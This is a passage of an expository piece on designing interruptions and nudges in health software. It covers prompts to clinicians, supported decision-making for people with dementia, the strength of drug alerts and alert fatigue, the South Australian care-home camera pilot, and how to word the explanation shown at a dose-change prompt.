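Compulsion needs a stronger justification. Sunstein and Thaler cite three criteria from the political theorist Dennis Thompson: the person's judgement is impaired, the intervention is temporary and reversible, and it prevents serious and irreversible harm. A block on a tenfold overdose typed by mistake meets all three if a pharmacist can lift it. A permanent block on this woman's usual dose would not meet these criteria, because she is thinking clearly and her doctor considers either dose acceptable.

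### If no pause is neutral

Sunstein and Thaler would deny that the neutral screen is neutral, because it has to list one dose first. They describe a study to show that even people who try hard not to influence an answer can fail. Researchers asked how much people would pay to reduce their risk of death or injury on the road. They started some people at £25 and others at £75, hoping the starting figure would make little difference. For a cut of 4 in 100,000 in the annual risk of death, the first group's maximum willingness to pay was £149, while the second group's minimum was £232.

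A critic in Cato Unbound replies that presenting paternalism as inevitable is itself framing, because it leads people to ask only how to steer others, not whether to. The warning is fair, but it does not provide a neutral order for the list of doses.

Much of the distinction still holds even if no pause is perfectly neutral, because some pauses influence people more than others, and a developer can measure by how much. In an invented example, 1,000 patients see the two doses in each order, and 52% choose the reduction when it comes first and 48% when it comes second. Ticking the reduction in advance raises the 52% to 80%. Some effect of order is unavoidable, but showing each order to half the patients balances it out overall. The 28-point increase results from a decision to tick the box.

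The developer's intention also matters. Hausman and Welch concede that a doctor's smile or air of authority may persuade a patient more than the argument does, but they maintain that "a huge difference in aim and attitude remains" between trying to give someone reasons and trying to get a particular answer. Intentions are hard to inspect, but if a clearer screen leads more people to refuse, a developer who wants them to decide on the basis of reasons will be pleased, while one who wants them to accept will change it back.

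How easy it is to refuse does not depend on neutrality. Sunstein and Thaler accept that there is a continuum between steering and blocking, and that a planner respects choice to the extent that people can easily depart from the plan. A pause can therefore reasonably be called "neutral" if swapping the options changes few answers and no answer takes noticeably more effort than another.

### Steering clinicians for their patients' benefit

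In hospitals, the person who has to respond to a prompt is often a clinician, but the result affects the patient. A series of trials in cancer care shows how much this changes the ethics.

Most people with cancer die without a documented discussion of what they want from treatment, partly because oncologists overestimate how long their patients will live. In *Effect of Integrating Machine Learning Mortality Estimates With Behavioral Nudges to Clinicians*, Manz, Parikh and colleagues (2020) tested a way to prompt these "serious illness conversations" at nine cancer clinics of the University of Pennsylvania Health System. Software used health records to predict each patient's risk of dying within 180 days. Every Thursday, clinicians received an email showing how many conversations they had held in the past four weeks and how they compared with their peers. It linked to a list of up to six patients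 with the highest predicted risks among those due the following week, leaving out anyone below 10%. On the morning of each listed patient's appointment, clinicians received a text message reminding them to consider having the conversation, unless they had opted out for that patient or someone had held one with the patient in the previous two months.

The trial had a *stepped-wedge* design, in which every clinic eventually gets the intervention but the starting dates are random. All the clinics gave usual care for the first four weeks. The researchers then introduced the prompts in two of the eight clinic groups every four weeks, to separate the effect of the prompts from any general trend. The trial ran from June to November 2019 and covered 78 clinicians and 14,607 patients.

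Documented conversations rose from 1.3% to 4.6% of all patient encounters, and from 3.6% to 15.2% of encounters with high-risk patients. The adjusted increase for high-risk patients was 11.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.2 to 15.5 in the paper's results table, though its text gives the upper limit as 12.5). All the clinicians had already been trained in these conversations and had received weekly emails comparing their numbers for about a year, so the gain came on top of both. The researchers counted notes that used a particular template in the patient's record, so some of the increase could be better record-keeping. About 85% of encounters with high-risk patients still had no such note.

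Manz, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Long-term Effect of Machine Learning–Triggered Behavioral Nudges on Serious Illness Conversations*, followed the clinics for 40 weeks and found that the effect lasted. By then the study included 20,506 patients. Conversations took place in 13.5% of high-risk encounters with the prompts and 3.4% without them. Among patients who died, the share who had chemotherapy or immunotherapy in their last 14 days fell from 10.4% to 7.5%. The adjusted analysis suggests a much larger fall, with the odds down by three-quarters, but the size of the effect is very uncertain because only 24 patients in the comparison group had received such treatment. Deaths in hospital, intensive care admissions and hospice use did not change significantly. The study did not measure patients' mood or quality of life.

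A later study by Takvorian, Gabriel and colleagues (2024), *Clinician- and Patient-Directed Communication Strategies for Patients With Cancer*, kept the text reminders for everyone and tested two additions among 4,450 high-risk patients. With reminders alone, 11.2% of patients had a documented conversation within six months. The figure was 11.5% when clinicians also received weekly comparisons with colleagues, and the same when patients were instead sent a short questionnaire to prepare them. With both additions it was 14.1%, which was only just a statistically significant difference from reminders alone. Peer pressure may therefore have contributed little to the original result.

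The wider evidence shows an effect in the same direction, but much of it is weak. Poco, Shah and Malhotra (2026), in *Enhancing goals of care discussions*, reviewed 51 studies of nudges to clinicians and estimated that the nudges multiply the odds of a documented discussion by 3.3, or by 2.2 in the randomised trials. None of those trials had a low risk of bias. Only two of the 51 studies measured the quality of communication, and both found an improvement.

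### Whose autonomy a pause protects

Judged by the five questions, the Pennsylvania prompts are a mild nudge to the clinician. She keeps all her options, knows about the prompts and can opt out with a click. She also has a weaker claim than a patient would to be free of such pressure, because a hospital gives clinicians discretion for their patients' sake and can reasonably remind them to use it. The patient may gain some control, because the conversation lets him influence decisions that might otherwise be made out of habit.

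That gain depends on what the prompt asks for. A reminder to find out what a patient wants leaves the answer to the patient, whereas a reminder to recommend hospice steers the patient through the doctor. Managers can slip from the first kind to the second if they judge prompts by how much treatment they prevent. In Takvorian and colleagues' trial, 62% of the 1,166 patients who answered the questionnaire were willing to go through "everything" to potentially live longer. Patients may think differently once they know their prognosis, but the figure is a good reason not to count a reduction in chemotherapy as a success in itself. Also, 12% did not say they wanted to know "all the details", so a clinician who receives a prompt should first ask how much the patient wants to hear.

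A trial in Tennessee used a stronger nudge and kept the two decisions separate. Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithm-Based Palliative Care in Patients With Cancer*, studied 562 patients with advanced cancer at 15 clinics. Software identified people who might benefit from palliative care, which treats symptoms and distress and can accompany cancer treatment. At seven of the clinics, the referral went ahead unless the clinician opted out within 48 hours. The message to clinicians included a request to give a reason for opting out. They opted out for only 31 of 296 patients. A coordinator then phoned the other 265 and offered a visit, and 166 agreed.

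Within 12 weeks, 44% of patients at these clinics saw a palliative care specialist, compared with 8% at the others. Clinicians had to justify overriding the default, but patients were asked whether they wanted a visit, and many did not say yes. The default clearly changed what clinicians did, but it is less clear whether it left patients better off. The visits did not measurably improve patients' quality of life or their sense of being heard, although only about half of those who joined the survey completed a follow-up.

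Doctors also nudge patients directly, and opinions on this are mixed. *Perspectives on using decision-making nudges in physician-patient communications* found that physicians and lay people generally considered nudging ethical in hypothetical end-of-life decisions. In *Critical Care Physicians’ Perspectives on Nudging in Communication*, some doctors thought nudges helpful when the right course was fairly clear but worried about "gray areas, like palliative care decisions". The patient's values matter most in those decisions, so software should be most restrained there too.

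One way to respect those values is to ask patients how much influence they want. In *Choosing how to decide*, Abernethy (2026) proposes that clinicians let some patients choose whether to receive only information or also probing questions and a recommendation. The clinician should present this choice without a default, explain whose values any recommendation rests on, and let patients change their minds later. A pause could offer a similar choice between seeing only the options and also seeing what the patient's doctor would suggest. But Abernethy has in mind a clinician who knows the patient well, and software rarely has that knowledge, so it would be safer for the suggestion to come from the doctor than for the software to infer what the patient values.

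### Dementia, changing capacity and family approval

This assumes that the person at the pause can make the decision. Abernethy notes general agreement that *decision-making capacity* involves being able to understand the relevant facts, appreciate the nature of the decision, reason about it and communicate a choice. Capacity concerns a particular decision at a particular time. A man with dementia may be unable to weigh up heart surgery but able to decide when to go for a walk.

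The capacity to decide can also change within a day. If the woman with the sleeping tablets had early dementia, she might think clearly at ten in the morning and be confused by evening. Her prescription is not due for a week, so the software can wait until morning to present the question and continue her usual dose in the meantime. If she gives a different answer the next day, a pharmacist can talk to her. This is a simple form of *supported decision-making*, in which other people help someone reach her own decision, for instance with plainer words, more time or a friend in the room. The decision should pass to her daughter only if this support fails.

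Many systems involve the family much sooner. In *Balancing Safety and Autonomy*, Meng, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied how 45 people with cognitive impairment use health chatbots, memory-training programs and similar tools based on generative AI. Of these people, 22 had mild impairment, 12 moderate and 11 severe. The researchers interviewed 31 directly and learned about the other 14 from doctors or relatives.

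Meng and colleagues identified five ways the systems protect or support users. The systems limit what the AI will answer, bring in relatives or clinicians, use questions to keep people thinking, discourage very long conversations, and disclose risks or give someone control over settings. Caregivers mostly welcomed these measures. Almost all the participants with mild impairment, and many with moderate impairment, also found them restrictive or tiring.

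Family approval caused some of the sharpest resentment. A man of 60 with mild impairment tried to change the time of a reminder, but the app would not let him until a second person had confirmed it by face recognition. Another man said that he could decide some things himself, yet everything seemed to need someone else's approval: "I am an adult, and I should have my own dignity." The face check compels under the five questions, because the user cannot change the time unless a relative approves. That might be defensible for a reminder to take a drug whose timing is critical, if he has often missed doses, but it is absurd for a reminder to water the plants.

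Even a notice can compel someone who doesn't understand it. A woman in the study saw a warning that she should leave an issue to her family. She said she didn't fully understand it but stopped anyway. A designer who looked only at the buttons might think she was free to continue. A pause informs people only if they understand it, so developers need to test it with people who have the same impairments as its intended users.

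The systems try to keep people thinking, much as boosts do. When one man forgot where he had put his medicine, the software prompted him to consider whether he had opened a certain drawer the day before, and he gradually remembered. But the man who had encountered the face check found the constant questions exhausting and just wanted to chat and get information "like a normal person". An option to skip the questions would have suited both men.

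Meng and colleagues recommend adjusting protection to the person, for example by relaxing oversight for someone who consistently shows sound judgement on minor decisions. They also suggest using signals such as slow responses, which is reasonable if the software responds by offering a break or a simpler screen. Letting the software transfer decisions to a relative on the same evidence would be dangerous, since a slow answer may come from arthritis, poor eyesight or careful thought. Taking away someone's authority over her own care is itself a serious step, so a person should assess her first, and she should know that it is happening.

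Relatives' interests can differ from hers too. A daughter who has not slept properly for months may want her mother to stay on the sleeping tablets, or even to take more. The woman can guard against this while she is well by choosing who should help her and with which decisions. Meng and colleagues likewise want users to have a say in when caregivers become involved. She should still be heard after making that choice, so if she now objects to her daughter seeing her prescriptions, someone should find out why.

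The study cannot show how much harm family approval prevents, because it relied on people's recollections at one point in time and did not measure errors or injuries. It does show why satisfaction is a poor measure of success. Complaints almost disappeared among people with severe impairment. Some may have adapted, and one man with moderate impairment said that limited information now suited him. But others may have lost the ability to object, and for this group the researchers had only caregivers' accounts. One caregiver said the family click through the steps for a man who cannot manage them, "and he just follows."

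When someone else always presses the button, the pause informs the caregiver and may not inform the man. The screen could have a field for her to record what he seemed to want, separately from what she thinks best. Spitting out a tablet or pulling off a sensor should count as an objection and return the decision to a person who can look into it. The system should also record who answered each time, so that a nurse can see when he last answered for himself and try asking him again.

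## Choosing how strongly to interrupt

A pause that leaves every option open still fails if people click through it without reading. Making it harder to get past can catch more errors, but it also delays people who were right. So after deciding that a step needs a pause, a designer has to decide how hard it should be to get past. Most of the evidence on this comes from the software that hospital doctors use to order drugs and tests.

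### Four strengths of interruption

| Strength | What the user has to do | Main cost | When it is defensible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive notice | Nothing | People may not see it | The error does little harm, or the notice appears exactly where the user is already looking |
| Soft stop, passed with a click | Acknowledge it | A few seconds, and some of the attention that the next warning needs | The error could do real harm, and a fair share of the warnings are right |
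| Soft stop that demands a reason or the user's own password | Type or select something | More time, and worthless reasons if people pick whichever is quickest | Going ahead is sometimes right, and somebody will read the reasons |
| Hard stop | Give up, or get a third party's permission | Delayed or abandoned care, and the third party's time | Going ahead is almost never right, waiting is safe, and somebody can lift the block at any hour |

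Vendors and researchers do not always use these categories in the same way. *Efficacy and unintended consequences of hard-stop alerts in electronic health record systems* (Powers, Shiffman and colleagues, 2018) defines a hard stop much as the table does. But the systems in the review, as TechTarget reported, ranged from pop-up blocks to order forms with compulsory fields. A doctor can fill in a compulsory field alone, even by typing a single character, so in practice it is usually a soft stop that requires a reason. A password that she has to get from a pharmacist works more like a hard stop, even if the pharmacist never refuses.

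Requiring staff to respond to an alert does not guarantee that they will respond truthfully. *Monitoring the Implementation of Tobacco Cessation Support Tools* (Chen, Cutrona and colleagues, 2023) tracked an alert that reminded staff at seven American cancer clinics to ask patients about smoking. Staff clicked a button confirming that they had recorded the answers in 55% of the visits where the alert appeared, but the record contained the answers in only 32%. In at least 1,170 visits, therefore, staff confirmed an entry that was not in the record. The alert also came back ten minutes after anyone postponed it, so it appeared 2.7 times for each time staff completed it, and 12.7 times at one clinic. Staff spent about as long per visit postponing the alert (52 seconds) as dealing with it (53 seconds).

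### A red highlight and a telephone call

Clinicians in a busy emergency department often order a test that a colleague has already ordered. *Assessment of Unintentional Duplicate Orders by Emergency Department Clinicians* (Horng, Joseph and colleagues, 2019) studied a passive notice of these duplicates at a Boston hospital. If somebody had already ordered a test during the patient's visit, the order screen highlighted that test's checkbox in red. The highlight required no click and appeared before the clinician had decided whether to order the test, whereas a pop-up usually appears after she has finished the order.

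Duplicate laboratory orders fell from 4,485 in the year before the change to 2,731 in the year after. After adjusting for how busy the department was and other factors, the researchers estimated an immediate fall of 49%. They estimated a 40% fall for X-rays and other imaging, although the raw count fell by only 18%. Duplicate drug orders did not fall, but they were already rare. The study had no comparison hospital, so other changes might explain some of the improvement. But the department introduced the highlight for laboratory tests and imaging 16 months apart, and duplicates dropped each time, which makes coincidence less likely.

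Horng and colleagues summarise a study in which Procop and colleagues tried a hard stop on the same error. Doctors had to phone the laboratory if they wanted to repeat any of more than 1,200 tests. They phoned to override only 3% of the stops, and the policy avoided $183,586 in costs over two years.

That saving leaves out the time doctors spent on the phone. The 3% is also ambiguous, because doctors may have dropped the other 97% of orders because the tests were unnecessary or because phoning was too much trouble. The difference hardly matters for a second cholesterol test on the same day, but it would matter for a second potassium test in a patient whose heart rhythm had just changed. So the phone call seems defensible for a list of tests that are almost never worth repeating quickly, and the list needs regular checking. For everything else, the highlight is a better place to start because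 it causes so little trouble when it is wrong.

### A near-hard stop on two drugs

Warfarin prevents blood clots, and patients who take it are much more likely to bleed if they also take the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. *Evaluating Health Information Technology’s Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) describes a randomised trial, published in 2010, of software that blocked doctors from ordering the two together.

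In the trial, researchers randomly assigned nearly 2,000 resident physicians and nurse practitioners at two University of Pennsylvania Health System hospitals to two groups. In the comparison group, pharmacists continued to phone clinicians who had ordered both drugs and warn them about bleeding. In the other group, these clinicians saw a window saying that the software could not process the order, and that the combination was "completely prohibited" unless the patient urgently needed the antibiotic. Clinicians could get past it by phoning the pharmacy, or by entering that the antibiotic was to prevent a particular kind of pneumonia. The researchers call this a "nearly" hard stop because the second route needed no pharmacist. Clinicians used that route for only seven alerts.

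The university's ethics board was so confident in the block that it first questioned whether it was ethical to withhold it from the comparison group. The board approved the trial on condition that the researchers check monthly for harm.

The block had a large effect on prescribing. After 57% of the 194 alerts, clinicians did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. The figure was 13.5% in the comparison group, where the software recorded 148 occasions when the alert would have appeared. But the monthly checks found four patients in the alert group whose treatment had suffered. One waited three days for the antibiotic, and another, who was critically ill, never received it as a preventive treatment. Two others went without warfarin, one for a day and the other for three days. The ethics board ended the trial after about six months.

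The alerts involved only 52 patients, so about one in 13 of them had a delay or omission serious enough to count. Their records showed no infection or clot that the delays could have caused. It is unclear whether the block did more good than harm, because the researchers did not establish how many patients bled after receiving both drugs.

The trial's main measure was flawed because it counted every order that a clinician dropped for ten minutes as a success. A doctor who gave up on an antibiotic that her patient urgently needed would have improved the figure. The researchers found the four delays only because they looked for them separately. Buyers should look for the same flaw in measures used elsewhere.

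The trial also did not compare the block with a soft stop, so it cannot show how much of the benefit a weaker warning would have achieved. The block's effect declined after the first three months, though the two groups still differed at the end. Brian Strom, who led the trial, told HCPLive that hospitals should use such blocks "extremely judiciously". His example of a proper use was blocking a pregnant woman's prescription for isotretinoin, an acne drug that can cause birth defects. This fits the table, since waiting for an acne drug is safe and there is almost never a good reason to override the block.

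Later experience in Japan suggests that a strong stop on a short list of drug pairs can be workable, though it does not prove that the stop prevents harm. *Physicians’ responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides* (Nasuhara, Sakushima and colleagues, 2015) covers a year of alerts at Hokkaido University Hospital. The software warned only about pairs ruled out in the drugs' official leaflets. To override an alert, a doctor had to phone a pharmacist for a password, which changed daily, and then select a reason.

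The system logged 1,449 alerts in a year, or about one for every 185 prescriptions. Many were repeats, some of them because doctors had clicked "cancel" to dismiss the warning, found that this cancelled the prescription, and started again. Counting each combination of doctor, patient and drug pair once left 170 alerts. Doctors dropped the order in 59 of these cases and went ahead in the other 111, even after contacting a pharmacist.

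The patients' records contained no incident from these combinations up to 28 months later. With only 111 cases, the true rate of harm could still be nearly 3%, by the same rule of thumb used for Utah's 250 renewals. Even so, the results suggest some alerts that the hospital could soften. For one pair, a statin with a fibrate (both lower blood fats), doctors went ahead 35 times and stopped eight times. Nearly all of them selected "others" as their reason, which didn't help in deciding whether they were right.

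### What the reviews found

Results across many studies are more favourable, but less reliable than they appear. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (Bell, Khimji and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 69 studies of alerts that appear while a clinician is prescribing. Prescribing improved in 58 of them (84%).

The share of studies that found an improvement depends heavily on the type of study. Eight of the 13 randomised trials found one (62%), compared with 50 of the 56 studies that compared prescribing before and after an alert or followed it over time (89%). Weaker designs tend to overstate the benefit of an alert. Hospitals often introduce one after a run of bad cases, and the next few months would probably have been better anyway. Only 12 of the 56 studies took account of seasonal changes, which matter a lot for drugs such as antibiotics. The randomised trials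 had problems too, as only two clearly kept the people enrolling participants from knowing which group came next.

Counting improvements also leaves out their size and side effects. The Pennsylvania trial is among the eight successes because the block changed prescribing. Most of the studies did not measure what happened to patients. Of the 11 that did, seven found a benefit, such as fewer falls or less kidney damage. One found a rise in infections after surgery, although the researchers considered the rate acceptable.

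All four studies that used only passive alerts found better prescribing. They are weak evidence that interruption is unnecessary, because none was a randomised trial and hospitals may well choose passive alerts for the errors that are easiest to fix.

Results also vary with the action an alert is meant to prompt. *The role of electronic health records systems in de-implementing low-value care*, a review of attempts to stop unnecessary tests and treatments in primary care, found clearly favourable results in only 12 of 28 studies of alerts. A warning that a dose is ten times too high gives a doctor new information, but a pop-up adds little when she already suspects that an antibiotic will not help and is facing a worried parent.

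### Why clinicians override most alerts

*Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* (Khan and Schnipper, 2026) cites a count from one large American academic health system, where interruptive alerts appeared 53,106 times a month in inpatient care and took up about 71 hours of clinicians' time. That is just under five seconds per alert, which is hardly enough to read about a drug interaction and think about the patient. Earlier research cited in the paper found that clinicians ignored as many as 96% of alerts.

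Drug allergy alerts are among the alerts that prescribers override most often. Masud, Cimino and Colicchio (2026), in *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, counted 101,492 of them at the University of Alabama at Birmingham Hospital in 2023, an average of 11 for each patient who had any. Prescribers overrode 98.9% of them, and the rate was almost the same when the recorded reaction was potentially life-threatening (98.5%) as when it was not (98.9%).

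Alert fatigue probably explains some of this. Doctors at the hospital told the researchers that they often expected these alerts and picked a meaningless reason to get past them. But most of the alerts also seem to have been wrong. Only 9.7% were for the drug on the patient's allergy list, and the rest were for a related one. In 70% of cases the patient had received the drug before, and in 52% the patient had received it since the allergy was recorded. Masud and colleagues estimate that the hospital could switch off between 52% and 70% of the alerts. The lower figure is safer, because a dose given before the allergy was recorded might have caused the reaction. Even a later dose does not prove that the patient tolerated the drug, so the software should check for a recorded reaction before suppressing the alert.

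A calculation shows why a high override rate can be correct. Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 drug orders are dangerous. The software flags 90% of the dangerous orders (its *sensitivity*) and lets 90% of the safe ones through without an alert (its *specificity*).

- It flags 9 of the 10 dangerous orders.
- It also flags 99 of the 990 safe orders.
- Of the 108 alerts, 9 are true, or about 8%. This share is the alert's *positive predictive value*.

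A doctor who judged every alert perfectly would override the other 99, or about 92%, while one who never read them would override 100%. These rates differ by only eight percentage points, so a manager who sees a rate of 95% cannot tell which kind of doctor she employs without looking at a sample of the overridden orders.

If the specificity rises to 99%, the software still flags 9 dangerous orders but only about 10 safe ones, so nearly half of the alerts are true. Each alert then deserves a doctor's attention, and it would be alarming if doctors overrode nine in ten.

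Raising specificity usually lowers sensitivity, because the easiest way to cut false alerts is to require stronger signs of danger. Many hospital committees dislike that trade-off. One member told Khan and Schnipper that the balance leans towards the view that "over alerting is better than under alerting". But an alert prevents harm only if somebody acts on it. Suppose doctors act on 40% of true alerts when nearly all alerts are false, and on 80% when about half are true. The original software then stops 3.6 dangerous orders per 1,000 (9 × 0.4). A stricter version that catches only 7 of the 10 dangerous orders, with 99% specificity, stops 5.6 (7 × 0.8) and sends 17 alerts instead of 108. The 40% and 80% are invented, and a hospital would need to measure its own rates, but they do not have to differ by much for the stricter version to stop more dangerous orders.

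The rarity of dangerous orders also matters. If only one order in 1,000 is dangerous, software with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity still produces about 11 false alerts for each true one. An alert may therefore be useful on a ward of frail patients, where dangerous orders are more common, but a nuisance in the rest of the hospital.

### Fewer alerts in intensive care

Intensive care is a good place to test whether fewer alerts work better. The review *Drug–drug interactions in critically ill patients* reports that intensive care clinicians override about 90% of interaction warnings, and that about 84% of those overrides seem appropriate because the warnings are minor. On those figures, clinicians wrongly override about 14 of every 100 warnings. Much of the problem is that the warnings weren't written for intensive care. A reminder to monitor a patient's heart rhythm is useful in a clinic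 but unnecessary when the patient is already on a heart monitor.

*The effect of ICU-tailored drug-drug interaction alerts on medication prescribing and monitoring* (Bakker, Klopotowska and colleagues, 2019) sets out the plan for a Dutch trial of alerts adapted to intensive care units. Like the Pennsylvania trial of prompts to oncologists, this one used a stepped-wedge design, with units switching to the adapted alerts in turn. After the switch, doctors received alerts only about drug interactions highly relevant in intensive care.

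The trial included 9,887 patients. With the adapted alerts, patients received 12% to 14% fewer high-risk drug combinations. When patients did receive one, staff were more likely to monitor them properly. Stays in intensive care were also shorter.

The effect on prescribing was modest, and doctors knew which alerts they were getting. The shorter stays are encouraging but harder to explain, since avoiding roughly one risky combination in eight would probably not change the length of most patients' stays. But this was one of the two randomised trials in Bell and colleagues' review that clearly concealed the allocation, which makes it better evidence than most. Switching off the less important warnings also reduced the use of dangerous combinations, rather than increasing it as the committee member feared.

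### The care-home cameras in South Australia

False alarms take up more staff time in a care home, because somebody has to walk to the resident to check whether the alarm is real. South Australia's health department, SA Health, learned this in a 12-month pilot that began in March 2021. It installed cameras and microphones in Northgate House, a specialist residential mental health service, and in the aged care service at Mount Pleasant District Hospital, both of which it ran. The consultancy PwC evaluated the pilot.

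The project followed a scandal at an Adelaide nursing home, where a resident's daughter uncovered abuse by a carer with a hidden camera in 2015. InnovationAus' *‘Botched’ aged care AI camera trial generates 12,000 false alerts* reported that 41 of the 57 residents, or their guardians, agreed to have the devices switched on in their bedrooms.

Software analysed the pictures and sound for signs of falls, screams and calls for help. When it detected one, it texted a monitoring centre elsewhere, where an operator phoned the care staff. The operators did not look at the footage, according to Alalouff, who covered the evaluation for the security trade outlet IFSEC Insider. There were good privacy reasons for this, but it meant operators could not weed out false alarms, so every one went through to a care worker, who might be washing someone at the time.

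SA Health and the two sites had expected up to 10 false alerts a day. iTnews' *South Australia's aged care AI trial produced 12,000 false alarms* reported that they got about three times as many, or more than 12,000 over the year. If each took five minutes to check, the two sites would have lost nearly three hours of care every day.

Staff set off many of the alerts by doing their jobs. When a care worker dropped to one knee to help a resident, the software often registered a fall. In October 2021 the project added a "sit-fall" category to deal with crouching, and false alerts jumped. Another category was labelled "violence", so a worker helping a resident could set off an alert that implied abuse. After complaints, the project renamed it "assist" (InDaily, *Thousands of false alerts in ‘botched’ aged care CCTV trial*, 2022).

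The supplier kept trying to fix the system by turning down the microphones, adding cameras to cover blind spots and training the software to tell a person from a coat on a chair. Detection rose from fewer than 2% of real events between July and December 2021 to 22% in the last three months. The system still missed most events, so staff could not trust that an alert was real, or that there was no incident when the system stayed silent.

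By the final months, staff could not answer every alert, and the project had introduced a way to pause the system when it became too much. At least once, they did not respond to an alert that had correctly detected a resident's fall.

The state's health minister, Chris Picton, compared it to the boy who cried wolf, and some staff may have stopped believing the alerts. But PwC wrote that staff were "no longer able to respond to every alert", which suggests that they also ran out of time. Training can persuade staff to take alerts seriously, but it cannot give a care worker enough time to respond to all 30.

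PwC found no evidence that the system had made care better or worse. Most residents were not bothered by the false alarms, and some liked the extra visits. Dementia Australia's *Review into Technology and CCTV in aged care South Australia* (2022) was more critical, concluding from the pilot that surveillance may disrupt care and so lower its quality. Staff reported that answering alerts delayed care and medicines, but the evaluation found no measurable decline in the quality of care. PwC also cautioned that it had not assessed the technology's capabilities, and that the project may have allowed too little time to adapt the technology to a care home.

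The pilot cost A$839,564 against a budget of A$785,000. A written government answer, *Aged-Care CCTV Trial* (Parliament of South Australia, 2022), records that the cameras stayed on the walls after the pilot ended but no longer operated.

### A procedure for choosing, limiting and retiring interruptions

PwC recommended testing such a system more thoroughly before switching it on across a whole care home. The steps below start earlier and continue for as long as the interruption remains in place.

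1. Write down the error, the response that would prevent it, and who is able to give that response. A doctor at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston complained to Khan and Schnipper about having to answer alerts for antiseptic wipes that a nurse could order. If nobody who receives the alert can do anything about the problem, do not send it.

2. Try to prevent the error without interrupting anyone. A red highlight on the order screen may be enough, or the hospital may need to correct its allergy lists. One clinical leader in the same study observed that people "always pick the computer solution" because changing how staff work is harder.

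3. Run the alert silently, so that the software records when it would have appeared but nobody sees it. Brigham and Women's does this for a few weeks, sometimes a month. Then ask clinicians or care workers to judge a sample of the cases, including some that the software did not flag, and work out what share of the alerts would have been true. In South Australia, a week of silent running with the staff going about their normal work would probably have exposed the crouching problem. Rare errors need a much longer run.

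4. Choose the weakest interruption that is likely to work. Before using a hard stop, phone the override number at three in the morning and see who answers. Somebody should also contact any clinician who abandons a blocked order, on the same day, to ask whether the patient still needs the drug. In the Pennsylvania trial, that call might have shortened the three-day delays to one.

5. Set a limit on how many interruptions one person can receive in a shift, counting those from every device and not only the new one. Decide beforehand what will happen if the total goes over. The South Australian project expected 10 false alerts a day and carried on at 30. With a firm limit, a new alert has to displace an old one, or the provider has to pay for more staff.

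6. Introduce the alert on some wards before others, in random order if possible, and measure what happens to patients as well as what clinicians click. Look specifically for people whose care the alert delayed, and agree in advance on how many such cases would end the experiment.

7. Give every alert an owner and an expiry date, after which it switches off unless the owner can show that it still prevents enough harm to justify the interruptions. Without a date, alerts tend to accumulate. The information systems specialist whom Khan and Schnipper interviewed admitted that reviews of existing alerts had slipped, and that changing one could take months of committee meetings. Evidence is often missing too. *A Tool for Evaluating Medication Alerting Systems* asked hospital staff whether their alerts were effective, and none of the 17 who answered could offer any evidence either way.

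A low acceptance rate is a reason to examine an alert, but not enough on its own to remove it. An alert that is right once in 50 times may be worth keeping if that one time prevents a death and the other 49 take five seconds each. Even if doctors accept an alert half the time, it may be worth removing if they would have caught the error anyway. After switching an alert off, its owner should continue for several months to count the errors it was meant to prevent, and restore it if the count rises.

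## Writing the explanation shown at the pause

An interruption can reach the right person at the right moment and still fail because she cannot tell what the software is about to do. She may also have little time to work it out. At the American health system mentioned in the last section, clinicians spent just under five seconds on each alert.

### One proposal, two messages

Mrs Ellis, an invented care-home resident of 84 with dementia, takes 0.5 mg of lorazepam, a sedative, at nine every evening. Her doctor has prescribed a range of 0.5 to 1 mg. The home's software can propose a dose within that range, but a nurse has to approve any increase. Since Monday, a sensor has recorded Mrs Ellis getting out of bed much more than usual. At two o'clock on Thursday afternoon, the nurse in charge sees this message:

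> Agitation risk HIGH (87%). Sedation optimisation recommended. Key factors: night-time activity, age, diagnosis.
>
> [Confirm] [Cancel]

The message leaves out the resident's name, the drug and the dose. The nurse cannot tell whether 87% is the chance that somebody is agitated or the chance that more sedation would help. "Cancel" might mean rejecting the increase or cancelling tonight's tablet. The same confusion led doctors at Hokkaido University Hospital to cancel whole prescriptions. The sensor records only movement, so "agitation" is a guess. According to *From Algorithm to Bedside*, a guide to AI for clinicians, a tool is not ready for practice if nobody can explain what should happen differently when its output appears.

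To decide, the nurse needs to know what the software proposes, when the change would take effect, the main reasons and the data behind them, what is missing or uncertain, what else she could do, and what will happen if nobody answers. A better message would be:

> **Mrs Ellis: raise tonight's lorazepam from 0.5 mg to 1 mg?**
>
> Due at 9 pm. If nobody answers by 8.45 pm, she gets her usual 0.5 mg.
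>
> Why the software proposes this: her bed sensor recorded her getting up 5, 6 and 5 times on the last three nights. Her usual is once or twice.
>
> Not known: why she gets up. The sensor cannot tell distress from a trip to the toilet. Her last pain check was 12 days ago.
>
> Medicine changes in the last two weeks: on Monday, her water tablet moved from 8 am to 5 pm.
>
> Risk of the higher dose: a fall or confusion is more likely.
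>
> [Keep 0.5 mg] [Give 1 mg tonight only] [Keep 0.5 mg and ask the doctor] [See sensor times and medicine chart]

The first two lines take about seven seconds to read, and the whole message about half a minute. A nurse who reads only those two lines still knows what the software proposes, and that Mrs Ellis will get her usual dose if an emergency takes the nurse away. The usual dose is the fallback because it is the lower one, and nobody can take back a tablet she has swallowed.

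The line about the water tablet may matter most. Water tablets make people pass urine for several hours, so one taken at five in the afternoon could easily be why she is getting up. More lorazepam would not reduce how often she needs the toilet, and it would make her less steady on the way there. The model that proposes doses does not use the medicine chart, but the message lists recent changes because a nurse can spot a cause that the model cannot find.

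Each button that sets the dose shows what Mrs Ellis will get, and "tonight only" prevents one bad week from permanently raising her dose. The 87% was removed because the nurse could not act on it and because figures like it did not protect people from bad advice in the experiments described below.

### The same proposal for the resident and her daughter

The American Academy of Nursing's *Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, a position statement, holds that patients and families have a right to know when and how AI is being used in their care, as clinicians do. That does not mean they all need the same message. For Mrs Ellis, it could be:

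> You have been getting up a lot at night. What gets you up? Our computer has suggested a stronger sleeping tablet tonight. It might help you sleep, but it might also make you unsteady on your feet. Would you like your usual tablet or the stronger one? We can talk about it first.

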